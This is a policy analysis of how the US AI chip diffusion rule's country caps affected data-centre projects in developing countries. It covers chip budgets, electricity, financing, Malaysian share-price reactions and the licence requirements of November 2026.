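| Project | Chips bought or firmly planned, 2025 to 2027 | Share of country cap | Routes open | What seems to have acted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa: Cassava, Cape Town | 1,984 H200s | 4% | Low-volume exemption over two years, or a licence | Data-centre space and money |
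| Kenya: Microsoft and G42 | None ordered | 0% | Universal validated end user (UVEU) status for Microsoft | A payment guarantee, then electricity |
| Brazil: national supercomputer | About 1,360 GB300s | 10% | Licence | Errors in the tender |
| Mexico: Coatlicue | About 4,200 GB300s, judging by the budget | 32% | Licence | Budget, then site work |
| India: government programme | 45,081 chips of various makes | 36% to 53% | Exemptions, UVEU status for Google, licences | Too few users |
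| Indonesia: Indosat | 2,300 GB200s | 12% | Licence | Nothing: the purchase went ahead |
| Kazakhstan: Alem.Cloud | 496 H200s | 1% | Low-volume exemption | Nothing: the purchase went ahead |
| India: AM Intelligence | 9,000 Rubins | 160% to 230% | National validated end user (NVEU) status | The cap, without that status |
| Malaysia: Aolani, for ByteDance | 36,000 GB200s | 180% | NVEU status, but approval doubtful | The cap, or a lack of finance |
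| Armenia: Firebird | 6,144 B200s and 41,000 GB300s | 340% | NVEU status | The cap, without that status |

The share for India's government programme leaves out chips that would not have counted towards the cap, but the other rows count every chip. The table omits larger plans that had no completed order, such as Yotta's in India and Scala's in Brazil.

The last column involves some judgement, especially for Malaysia. Aolani's planned cluster cost many times what the company owned, so lenders might have stopped the purchase before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did.

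Foreign customers probably explain why the last three projects grew so large. A long contract with a big foreign company gives a project predictable income to borrow against, and the project does not have to find enough local firms that can pay. The cap would have mattered in these cases because a foreign customer had already removed the usual obstacles.

### Where the chips are

Most of the 120 or so Tier 2 countries are not in the table, and the main public data sets do not count the AI chips in each of them. Epoch AI tracks which companies own the world's AI chips, but those companies may keep the chips outside their home countries. Epoch AI also lists individual clusters with their locations, but *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the list covers only 10% to 20% of the computing power in existing clusters.

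In mid-2025 that list had two clusters above 16,000 H100-equivalents in developing countries other than China, both still planned. Epoch AI put Reliance's cluster in Jamnagar, India, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and YTL's in the Malaysian state of Johor at about 39,000. YTL's cluster would have used 78% of Malaysia's cap.

Counting later purchases, including chips on order, India, Malaysia and Armenia have reached roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents or more. South Africa and Indonesia are above 1,700, the yearly exemption for a single buyer, and Kazakhstan is below it. Other countries have probably passed 1,700 unnoticed, but few are likely to have come near 50,000.

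Cloud data show a similar concentration. University of Oxford researchers found AI chips in 132 of the 225 cloud regions (groups of linked data centres) run by nine large American, Chinese and European providers, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The regions with AI chips were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training models. Brazil was the only such host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. The count excludes local companies such as Yotta and Cassava, so a country missing from it may still have AI chips.

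Many rich countries have little AI cloud capacity either. OODA Loop, a technology news site, reports that a pilot count found public cloud chips suitable for training AI in only 13 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The United States and 17 of its 18 favoured partners belong to the OECD, so at least five countries that would have faced no cap had no such chips. A shortage of chips is therefore poor evidence that export limits are the cause.

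Supercomputers are even more concentrated. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, finds that high-income countries had 97% of the capacity of the world's 500 fastest listed machines in June 2025. China had 2%, leaving about 1% for all other developing countries. The ranking leaves out most commercial AI clusters, including the Indian and Malaysian ones.

The country cap was large by comparison. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and one country's cap was about 0.3% of that. Low-income countries together produce 0.3% of global GDP, so each one in Tier 2 could have held a share of the world's AI computing equal to the whole group's share of the world economy. The cap's share will shrink as the world's stock of chips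 grows.

### The price of a cluster

Few governments in developing countries have AI budgets near the $1.25 billion that it cost to fill the cap with H100s in early 2025.

The best evidence is *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its figures run to June 2026. The ten largest spenders account for about 90% of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

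A government with $300 million could have bought at most 12,000 H100s, a quarter of the cap. The real number would be lower, because CNAS's spending figures include AI models and data, and count announced plans as well as money already spent.

Some public projects are far smaller. The University of Cape Town received 71 million rand, about $4.2 million, to build shared AI computing for African researchers. If it spent all of it on H100s at $25,000 each, it could buy 168, a tenth of one year's exemption. The university hopes to serve about 300 users at five or more institutions by the third year.

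Public budgets suggest that a national computing programme would seldom have reached the cap by itself. But private companies placed the orders that would have exceeded it, and public budgets are a poor guide to what those companies can afford.

### Loans and import duties

High interest rates raise the cost of a cluster modestly. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion for 13,000 GB300s, nearly enough to fill the cap, and repays the loan in five equal yearly payments. At 8% interest it pays about $250 million a year. At 15% it pays $298 million, or 19% more.

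The same rise in interest has a much larger effect on a power station, which lasts longer. With payments spread over 25 years, it increases the yearly payment by 65%. Expensive capital may therefore hold back AI more through the electricity supply than through the chips.

Import duties can matter almost as much as interest rates. The 16% duty that Malagon and colleagues assumed for Brazil would add $160 million to a $1 billion cluster. If the company borrowed that money too, its yearly payments would rise by 16%, nearly as much as they would if the interest rate rose from 8% to 15%.

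These calculations assume that someone will lend the money. The World Bank says that domestic investors in developing countries may lack the money for computing projects, and that political instability and unpredictable regulation often deter foreign investors. Banks lent DayOne billions for its data centres in Johor, while Cassava was still seeking investors for its African sites.

### Electricity

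The price of electricity matters less than whether the supply is reliable. A country that filled its cap with GB300s would need about 29 megawatts. Running them all year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $25 million, a tenth of the yearly loan payment at 8% interest. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total yearly cost by only about 9%.

Power cuts are more expensive. If the supply failed for five hours a day, as Kenya's president said it does in parts of his country, a cluster without backup would be idle 21% of the time, and each working hour would cost 26% more. The owner could run diesel generators instead, but would have to buy the generators and the fuel.

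Many developing countries have unreliable electricity. The World Bank cites a 2020 International Energy Agency study that found that more than 60% of developing countries face significant energy security challenges. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) calls reliable electricity a major bottleneck and argues that it often determines where large technology companies build.

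The size of the grid matters too. Twenty-nine megawatts is about 1% of Kenya's record demand, but it would be about a tenth in a country where demand peaks at 300 megawatts. Such a country might have to build a power station before it could use its full allowance of chips.

In larger countries, the problem is often connecting to the grid. Scala's planned campus in southern Brazil still needs a link to the national grid, even though it is beside an idle 3-gigawatt substation, according to Harithas. Good figures on connection times in developing countries are scarce. Construction alone can take more than two years, as at Microsoft's Hortolândia site. A US licence review takes far less time.

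*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the diffusion rule existed. About 12% of the projects had reported serious setbacks, such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers, and the true share is probably higher. The most commonly reported causes were politics and regulation in the host country, or a shortage of money, energy, skilled people or chips.

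Data centre projects in Malaysia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Kenya had above-average rates of setbacks, but so did those in France, Ireland and Japan. Richardson and colleagues warn that countries with unstable grids may attract few projects in the first place, and the setback rates don't count projects that were never proposed.

### Waiting for chips

The evidence on Nvidia's order queue is indirect. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That left about 4.4 million H100-equivalents for everyone else, including Chinese companies and most AI developers. All 120 Tier 2 countries together would have needed 6 million to fill their caps.

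Countries could therefore not all have filled their caps by early 2026 unless the hyperscalers had supplied or given up some of the chips. But the shortage would not necessarily have stopped any one country from filling its cap, because each cap was such a small part of the total.

Delivery times in the known cases were tolerable. AM Intelligence expected to receive its Nvidia Rubin chips five to seven months after ordering them, which is longer than a typical licence review takes. Smaller buyers may have waited longer or paid more because they had less to offer Nvidia.

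Chinese chips could have relieved the shortage only slightly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

### Paying customers

The shortage of customers is probably the most important obstacle, because it makes the others harder to overcome. A bank will finance expensive chips on a weak grid if a reliable customer has promised to pay for them, but cheap power and a short queue are little help without such a customer.

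A $1 billion cluster would need about $275 million a year to cover electricity and loan payments at 8%, before staff, repairs or profit. The World Bank puts US exports of cloud computing and data storage at $8.3 billion in 2023. Lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India and Kenya, bought about 2% of that, or $166 million, and low-income countries bought almost nothing. On these figures, a cluster that filled one country's cap would have needed more revenue than the US earned from cloud exports to all lower-middle-income countries combined.

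However, the trade figures greatly understate demand. They equal only about 4% of the revenue of the three largest American cloud companies, and a purchase from a company's local subsidiary may not count as an export. Demand has also grown since 2023. But the trade is split so unevenly between rich and poor countries that better data would probably still show a large gap.

Upper-middle-income countries bought 14%, or about $1.2 billion. Brazil and Mexico together made a third of developing countries' purchases, so they are better candidates than Kenya for a large cluster that serves local customers.

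India's subsidised computing programme still had too few users in October 2026, which shows that low prices alone do not create enough demand. Cassava did find enough customers for its chips in Africa, but it had far fewer chips than India's programme.

### Schemes to pay for American AI

By early 2026 the US government was treating finance as a major obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a summit in India that "the AI stack is expensive" and announced several schemes to help developing countries buy it from American companies, according to MeriTalk, a US news site on government technology.

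The Treasury is setting up a fund at the World Bank to help these countries overcome barriers to using AI. Four US agencies have also started AI programmes: the International Development Finance Corporation, the Export-Import Bank, the Trade and Development Agency and the Millennium Challenge Corporation. Kratsios gave no amounts for any of them. The State Department gave a figure of $200 million for its own programme, but that money is for AI-driven smartphones in the Indo-Pacific.

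A loan from one of these agencies could help a company such as Cassava, which has customers but needs capital. It would have done less for the Kenyan project, which lacked a guaranteed buyer rather than capital.

### The "handful of countries" argument

Defenders of the diffusion rule argued that it affected only a handful of countries, because most AI data centres were already in the United States and its favoured partners. The SemiAnalysis figures that Harithas cites support the premise. The United States had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and Tier 1 as a whole had more than three-quarters. Nine of the 18 partners had over a gigawatt planned, compared with four countries in all of Tier 2.

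Ownership makes the affected group look even smaller. By investment, American companies operated 48% of the projects that Richardson and colleagues studied and 56% of those meant for AI. Many of these companies could have avoided the cap as UVEUs. Domestic companies were the confirmed operators of only 11%. These shares are only a rough guide to Tier 2 because they include projects in Tier 1 countries, and no operator could be identified for 36% of the investment.

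Harithas replies that the argument "grossly understates the fallout" for the countries that were affected. He lists six that had staked their AI plans on getting more chips. Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are rich, but Malaysia, India and Indonesia are developing countries. He also expected Brazil to suffer more than any other Latin American country. Brazil and those three developing countries have about a quarter of the world's people, so even a few affected countries can hold a large share of the developing world's population.

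Harithas also thinks current low demand is a bad reason to limit future demand, and that countries would resent a formal limit even if they never reached it. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that a country without advanced chips cannot train large models of its own, however much it spends on skills or reforms its laws. If so, demand may stay low partly because countries lack the chips.

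Harithas is right that the number of countries is the wrong measure, but he goes too far in comparing the cap to telling a country that it is "not allowed to try". He says OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, and the cap allowed more than six times that much computing power, as measured by the rule. A country could have trained its own large models under the cap, and started another project if the first one failed.

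His objection is stronger for companies that wanted to sell computing power. An Indian cloud company needed tens of thousands of new chips to compete with Amazon, and NVEU status required approval from officials in Washington. The defenders could answer that BIS set no limits beyond 2027 and could have raised the caps as demand grew, but a company planning a data centre in 2026 could not know whether BIS would raise them.

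### What happened after May 2025

The US government's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the rule provides a rough test of whether the caps were the main obstacle. If they were, chip purchases in Tier 2 countries should have risen afterward.

In some places they did. The large projects of Firebird, Aolani and AM Intelligence all came after that date. But the largest deals were in rich countries. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes a May 2025 agreement that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, many times its former cap.

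Little changed elsewhere. The Kenyan data centre and the Brazilian and Mexican supercomputers were still only plans in autumn 2026. Malaysia's imports may even have fallen after the rush to import before the May 2025 deadline.

The increases are weak evidence that the caps had been limiting purchases. The caps had never applied, so the only change for buyers in May 2025 was that they no longer expected a limit.

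Other things changed at the same time. The Decoder reports that by January 2026 the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth. Buyers were therefore getting more computing power per chip. AI models also improved, which gave customers more reason to pay for them. According to CNAS, government computing projects had been growing faster since mid-2024, before the diffusion rule came out, and governments announced more of them in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. That count includes Tier 1 countries, which never faced a cap.

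New US rules also make the later months harder to interpret. The May 2026 guidance on companies from embargoed countries and the November 2026 licence requirements may have discouraged some purchases that the end of the caps would otherwise have allowed.

The projects that stayed stalled are more informative than a rise in orders, which can have many causes. A project still waiting for a payment guarantee a year after the caps ended must have had some other obstacle, and Kenya is the clearest example. The caps could have contributed to such a delay only if investors feared that the US would bring them back, or had already invested elsewhere.

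## What the tiers signalled to investors

A bank that doubts whether a data centre's tenants will get their chips may refuse to finance it, even in a country far below its cap. Malaysian construction shares fell sharply in January 2025, which suggests that investors had such doubts, though other news affected the same shares. The clearest evidence of lenders reacting this way came in November 2026, when the United States introduced new licence requirements for five countries and, within weeks, banks were delaying loans.

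### Why a cap can deter before anyone reaches it

A developer pays for land, a power connection and a building long before anyone installs chips. Operators usually buy GPUs and win their tenants' final commitments late in a project, according to the credit-rating agency Fitch, cited in 信報財經新聞's *美國收緊晶片管制 惠譽:拖累亞洲數據中心投資*. A lender therefore has to judge, perhaps two years ahead, whether a tenant will be able to import enough chips to fill the data centre.

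Suppose a developer borrows $500 million at 8% interest and repays it over 15 years, at about $58 million a year. If a tenant pays $80 million a year in rent, the developer has $22 million left for running costs and profit. Waiting six months for the tenant's chips would cost $29 million in loan payments alone, more than a year's surplus. If there is a 27% chance that no tenant ever arrives, the expected rent only just covers the loan payments. The bank would probably refuse to lend well before the risk got that high, because it earns the same interest however well the project does.

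Harithas argues that a company waiting to become a national validated end user (NVEU) could not control how long the US review took, and would still have to repay its loans and pay for staff, security and maintenance while its racks stood empty. Even after approval, the racks might stay empty because Nvidia could be short of chips. He bases this argument on how such projects are financed, and he wrote too early to have a record of missed payments or cancelled loans.

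The country cap added the risk that other buyers would use it up first, because a developer could not reserve a share for a tenant who had not yet ordered. A developer that began a data hall in 2025 might have opened it in 2027, after one large cloud company had used up the cap. The running totals that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised to publish would have helped lenders judge this risk, but a total close to the limit might also have prompted a rush of orders. The published limits also ended in 2027, years before most data-centre loans would end.

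These worries made sense only where buyers were likely to reach the cap. Five megawatts of GB300s would have used 17% of Kenya's cap, and no other buyer there had an order large enough to use the rest. Banks had much more reason to worry in Malaysia, where a single cluster could exceed the cap.

Southeast Asian developers also depend heavily on banks. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, finds that companies built only 16% of the region's data centres for their own use, compared with 48% of capacity in the United States. Landlords own the rest and finance them mainly with bank loans. A landlord in Johor therefore has to persuade a lender before building, whereas an American hyperscaler can pay for a building from its profits and wait for the chips.

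### Malaysian shares in January 2025

The earliest market evidence comes from the companies that build data centres. *Malaysia data centre plays face further risks, JPMorgan warns* (Hazim, 2025) reports that Sunway Construction lost 23% of its value in the first two weeks of 2025. Gamuda, Malaysia's largest builder, had lost about 10% by 17 January. JPMorgan downgraded both that day and estimated that tighter US chip rules could affect two-thirds of Malaysia's planned 4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

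Malaysia's index of construction shares fell 12.4%, erasing 7.48 billion ringgit (about $1.7 billion) of market value, according to a note from Maybank's investment bank. Maybank attributed the fall to uncertainty about the diffusion rule. Focus Malaysia summarised the note on 21 January in *US AI data centre regulations spark sell-down in Malaysian construction stocks*.

The difference between the two builders supports that explanation. Data centres made up more than half of Sunway Construction's outstanding orders but only 7% of Gamuda's, and Sunway's shares fell more than twice as far. JPMorgan calculated that every 1 billion ringgit of data-centre contracts changed Sunway's earnings by 16%. At that rate, a 23% fall in its share price would correspond to investors expecting it to lose about 1.4 billion ringgit of future work.

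But both shares had more than doubled in 2024, and JPMorgan thought they were still expensive. Some investors may have been waiting for a reason to sell. The falls also began before the rule came out on 13 January. Oracle had given investors some warning by publishing criticism of the planned controls on 19 December and 5 January, but it is hard to say how much of the early fall this explains.

Other brokers were calmer. Maybank cut its target prices but stayed positive about the construction industry, partly because it expected Malaysia to need many data centres for ordinary cloud computing and storage. TechNode Global reports that TA thought the trouble was probably temporary because the incoming Trump administration had time to adjust the rule, that RHB expected little direct effect on Malaysian technology companies, and that MIDF thought the fears about data centres might be overblown.

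JPMorgan and Maybank both forecast fewer projects. In Malaysian press reports of their notes, neither broker named a lease, loan or building that a company had cancelled because of the rule. Known purchases from early 2025 suggest that the deadline led some buyers to act sooner. Taiwan's GPU shipments to Malaysia reached a record in April, and Kazakhstan's government hurried to import its supercomputer.

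Share prices are a poor guide to how investors thought the rule would affect India. Reliance, which has the largest data-centre plans there, earns most of its money from oil, telecoms and shops, so doubts about one campus would hardly affect its share price. The government's computing programme is a better guide. Offers from Indian companies nearly doubled its size while the rule was still due to take effect.

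### DeepSeek and the recovery in May

Two weeks after the rule was published, the same shares fell again. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a cheap and powerful AI model, and investors began to doubt that the world needed so many chips and data centres. On 28 January The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reported falls in YTL's companies and in local technology shares (*DeepSeek drags down YTL, tech stocks* (2025)). DeepSeek cannot explain the losses that JPMorgan and Maybank described, because they came earlier. But a comparison of prices at the beginning and end of January would combine the two falls.

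If the rule had pushed the shares down, they should have risen when the US government dropped it, and many did. According to EdgeProp, the broker Kenanga said in July 2025 that shares in most of the main data-centre companies it followed had risen since the repeal.

That recovery is weak evidence, because the United States and China had agreed to cut tariffs on 12 May, the day before the announcement about the rule, and share prices rose in many countries that week. Some companies also hadn't recovered by July, when YTL Corp and the power company Tenaga Nasional were still among the biggest fallers of the year in Malaysia's main share index, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia’s AI-led stock rally falters in face of trade risks* (2025). The article mentions cheaper AI models and a rise in electricity prices that could add 10% to 14% to large data centres' operating costs.

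An event study could separate these causes better. This method uses earlier data to estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then looks for a difference around the date of the news. The difference is called the abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + βM)

Here R is the share's return on a given day and M is the market's return. The constants α and β come from the share's behaviour in the preceding months. The brokers' figures are raw price falls without this correction.

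A study of the diffusion rule should start in December 2024, when the industry already knew its outline, and stop before 27 January 2025, when the DeepSeek sell-off began. It should compare companies that depended on data centres with similar companies that did not. It should also include developers in Tier 1 countries, such as Australia's NextDC, which Harithas thought would win business that Malaysia lost. If the rule was the cause, Malaysian developers' shares should have fallen relative to Australian ones in January and recovered in May. For India, E2E Networks, a listed cloud company, would be a better test than Reliance.

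Even a careful event study would measure only what shareholders expected. To find out how many data centres the rule delayed, a researcher would need the dates of leases and loans in Tier 1 and Tier 2 countries before and after January 2025.

### What Oracle, Microsoft and Nvidia said

The companies that sell chips and cloud services argued that the rule would drive customers away. All three had money at stake.

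Oracle was the most persistent critic of the controls. Its executive Ken Glueck wrote three posts against them between December 2024 and February 2025. Harithas links these posts to Oracle's plans for Malaysia, so the company was defending an investment it had already announced.

Microsoft made the argument about confidence most directly. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that customers in Tier 2 countries could no longer be sure of buying the computing power they would need and might turn to China instead. The rule limited how much Microsoft could build in Malaysia, where its plans were close to the 7% limit, and the company wanted that limit removed. But the rule would also have helped Microsoft against smaller rivals by steering many foreign customers towards approved American hyperscalers, so its complaint carries a little more weight than Oracle's.

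Nvidia condemned the rule the day it came out, saying it threatened innovation and economic growth worldwide. The company had a simple motive, because it might lose a sale whenever BIS refused to license a chip.

### Whether a published allowance was clearer

A published limit can also reassure investors. Under ordinary licensing, a developer does not know how many chips officials will approve until they decide on its application, whereas the diffusion rule set limits in advance through the end of 2027.

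This was an improvement for countries that already needed licences. Harithas expected buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia to benefit, and the United Arab Emirates to welcome "the added clarity" after months of negotiating over Microsoft's partnership with G42. Kazakhstan's purchase of its national supercomputer fits his prediction.

Buyers in Malaysia, India, Indonesia and Brazil, by contrast, had been able to import AI chips without a licence, so even a generous limit gave them less certainty than no limit. The figures might also change. TA listed a tighter limit than 7%, or even a suspension of chip exports to Malaysia, among the risks for investors. The rule came out a week before a new president took office, so anyone who relied on its three-year schedule also had to assume that the next administration would keep it.

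### New drafts after the caps were dropped

Investors' doubts soon returned after the caps ended. In early July 2025, the press reported that the US government was drafting restrictions on AI chips for Malaysia and Thailand. Shares in NationGate, a Malaysian company that assembles AI servers, fell 14% in one day, EdgeProp reports.

Brokers tried to work out which developers had the safest customers. Kenanga thought Sunway Construction would suffer most from delays, because nearly half of its data-centre contracts came from companies other than the American hyperscalers. It expected less trouble for Gamuda, which worked mainly for large American technology companies. MIDF thought Google, Microsoft and Amazon could still bring in chips and might even hurry their orders, according to The Star's *Domestic data centre prospects unhindered* (2025). The article also quotes a research house as saying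 the end of the 7% limit left room for more AI capacity in Malaysia.

In March 2026 the press reported another draft, with new thresholds based on installation size. The Commerce Department withdrew its follow-up rule from White House review the same month. For a year and a half after May 2025, investors in Malaysia knew that some restriction might come, but not whom it would cover or what size of project it would apply to.

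### The licence requirements of November 2026

BIS answered part of that question on 16 November 2026, when it released a rule that took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS said chips sent to these countries were at risk of being diverted to China. All except Singapore were developing countries when the diffusion rule came out.

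Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet certain conditions, and so are subsidiaries of American parent companies. Morrison Foerster explains that the exporter has to report these sales.

Under a separate worldwide requirement, exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or the embargoed countries. That is about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s, less than half of what one buyer could have imported each year under the diffusion rule's low-volume exemption. BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one service over several buildings. Aolani's planned cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia would have almost 120 times the threshold's computing power.

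The requirement also affects data centres that already serve such customers. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The table compares the two rules for different buyers in Malaysia.

| Buyer | Diffusion rule | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| University wanting 100 H100s | No licence | Licence |
| American hyperscaler | Universal validated end user (UVEU) status, within the 7% limit | No licence, but the exporter reports the sale |
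| Australian developer | UVEU status within the 7% limit, or NVEU status | Licence |
| Malaysian cloud company wanting 20,000 GB300s | NVEU status, or a licence if Malaysia's cap had doubled | Licence |
| Cloud company renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese firm | Conditions on training the most advanced closed models | Licence, because of the customer |

The new rule has no country cap, so BIS could approve a project of any size. But it is stricter than the diffusion rule for small buyers, who could have used that rule's low-volume exemption, and for companies from allied countries such as Australia. American hyperscalers are better off under the new rule unless they rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

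### How investors and lenders responded

Shares fell again on 17 November. YTL Power, Nvidia's partner in Malaysia, lost nearly 10% and its parent company lost 8% (Latiff and Kok, *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble*, 2026). MN Holdings, another data-centre stock, fell as much as 19% during the day (EconoTimes, *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule*, 2026). Five companies' shares fell far enough to trigger a suspension of same-day short selling, or bets on a further fall (The Star, *Data centre-related stocks under pressure with five counters triggering IDSS suspension*, 2026).

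A scandal from the previous week could also explain these falls. It had drawn attention to Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over suspected diversion of chips to China, and investors in the region were already expecting closer scrutiny. Suppliers in Japan and Taiwan also lost more than 5%, so the market was not reacting only to the five countries' prospects.

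The banks' behaviour is better evidence because they told their borrowers what worried them. In September 2026 the Indonesian cloud company Zankore, which Indosat, Nokia and Nvidia are developing together, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion for Nvidia chips and related equipment. After the new rule, lenders including Citigroup and ING asked whether Zankore could legally import the chips and rent out their computing power, and what would happen if the United States delayed, refused or withdrew a licence. The original lenders have not managed to share the loan with other banks, and Zankore has not drawn any of it, according to *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

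Zankore's plan is also much larger than the earlier Indonesian orders. If Zankore spent the whole loan on GB300 clusters at 2025 prices, it could buy about 40,000 chips, three times Indonesia's cap under the diffusion rule. It would then have needed NVEU status, and its lenders would probably have asked similar questions about that status.

Other borrowers besides Zankore are in difficulty. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Bloomberg had not reported any cancellations. The projects served ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

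Manoj Purush, a Singapore lawyer, told Reuters that banks might demand proof of a US licence before releasing money for chips. A developer could then lose its main customer and still owe money for reserved power, construction and interest. Harithas described this danger in 2025, and the banks acted on it within three weeks of the new rule.

Suppliers also became cautious. Nvidia halted deliveries of AI servers to Thailand while it checked the orders, according to PostToday (2026), a Thai news site.

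Financing has not stopped, however. Borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December 2026, 45% more than in 2025, though they raised nearly all of it before the rule. Bankers told Reuters that they were still willing to lend to the right borrowers. Nvidia has offered guarantees to some customers, which could reduce the banks' risk.

In Johor, the property consultant Samuel Tan said capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective". He expected projects that relied on Chinese customers to have the most trouble (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Fitch made a similar forecast for the whole region.

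An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". But he also said that operators had reserved more electricity than they were sure to need, because locking in the price could be worth more than the penalty for not using it. Some of that capacity might therefore never have opened even without the rule.

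Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of the data-centre capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The share could be as high as 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. In Malaysia and Thailand it is above 45%.

The loans show that doubt about licences can hold up a project before BIS has refused anything. The diffusion rule would probably have had a smaller effect, since it presumed approval below the cap and put fewer conditions on Chinese tenants. Much of the banks' concern is about those tenants, whatever the host country. Lenders are asking the same questions about a site in South Korea, formerly in Tier 1, because the American company PaleBlueDot intends it to serve the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. A data centre in Brazil or Indonesia with only local customers would better indicate how lenders would have treated an ordinary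 Tier 2 project.

### How governments responded

Governments in the region avoided a public quarrel with the United States. Singapore said it was studying the rule, talking to affected companies and contacting US officials. It added that it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws.

Malaysia's government had more to lose, since data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The government also said that data centres in Malaysia must comply with the rule, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must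 comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on a trade blacklist. Malaysia's trade ministry responded by having its investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host the companies, lease them space or provide them with services. Under the diffusion rule, a government that formally promised this kind of cooperation could have doubled its country's cap.
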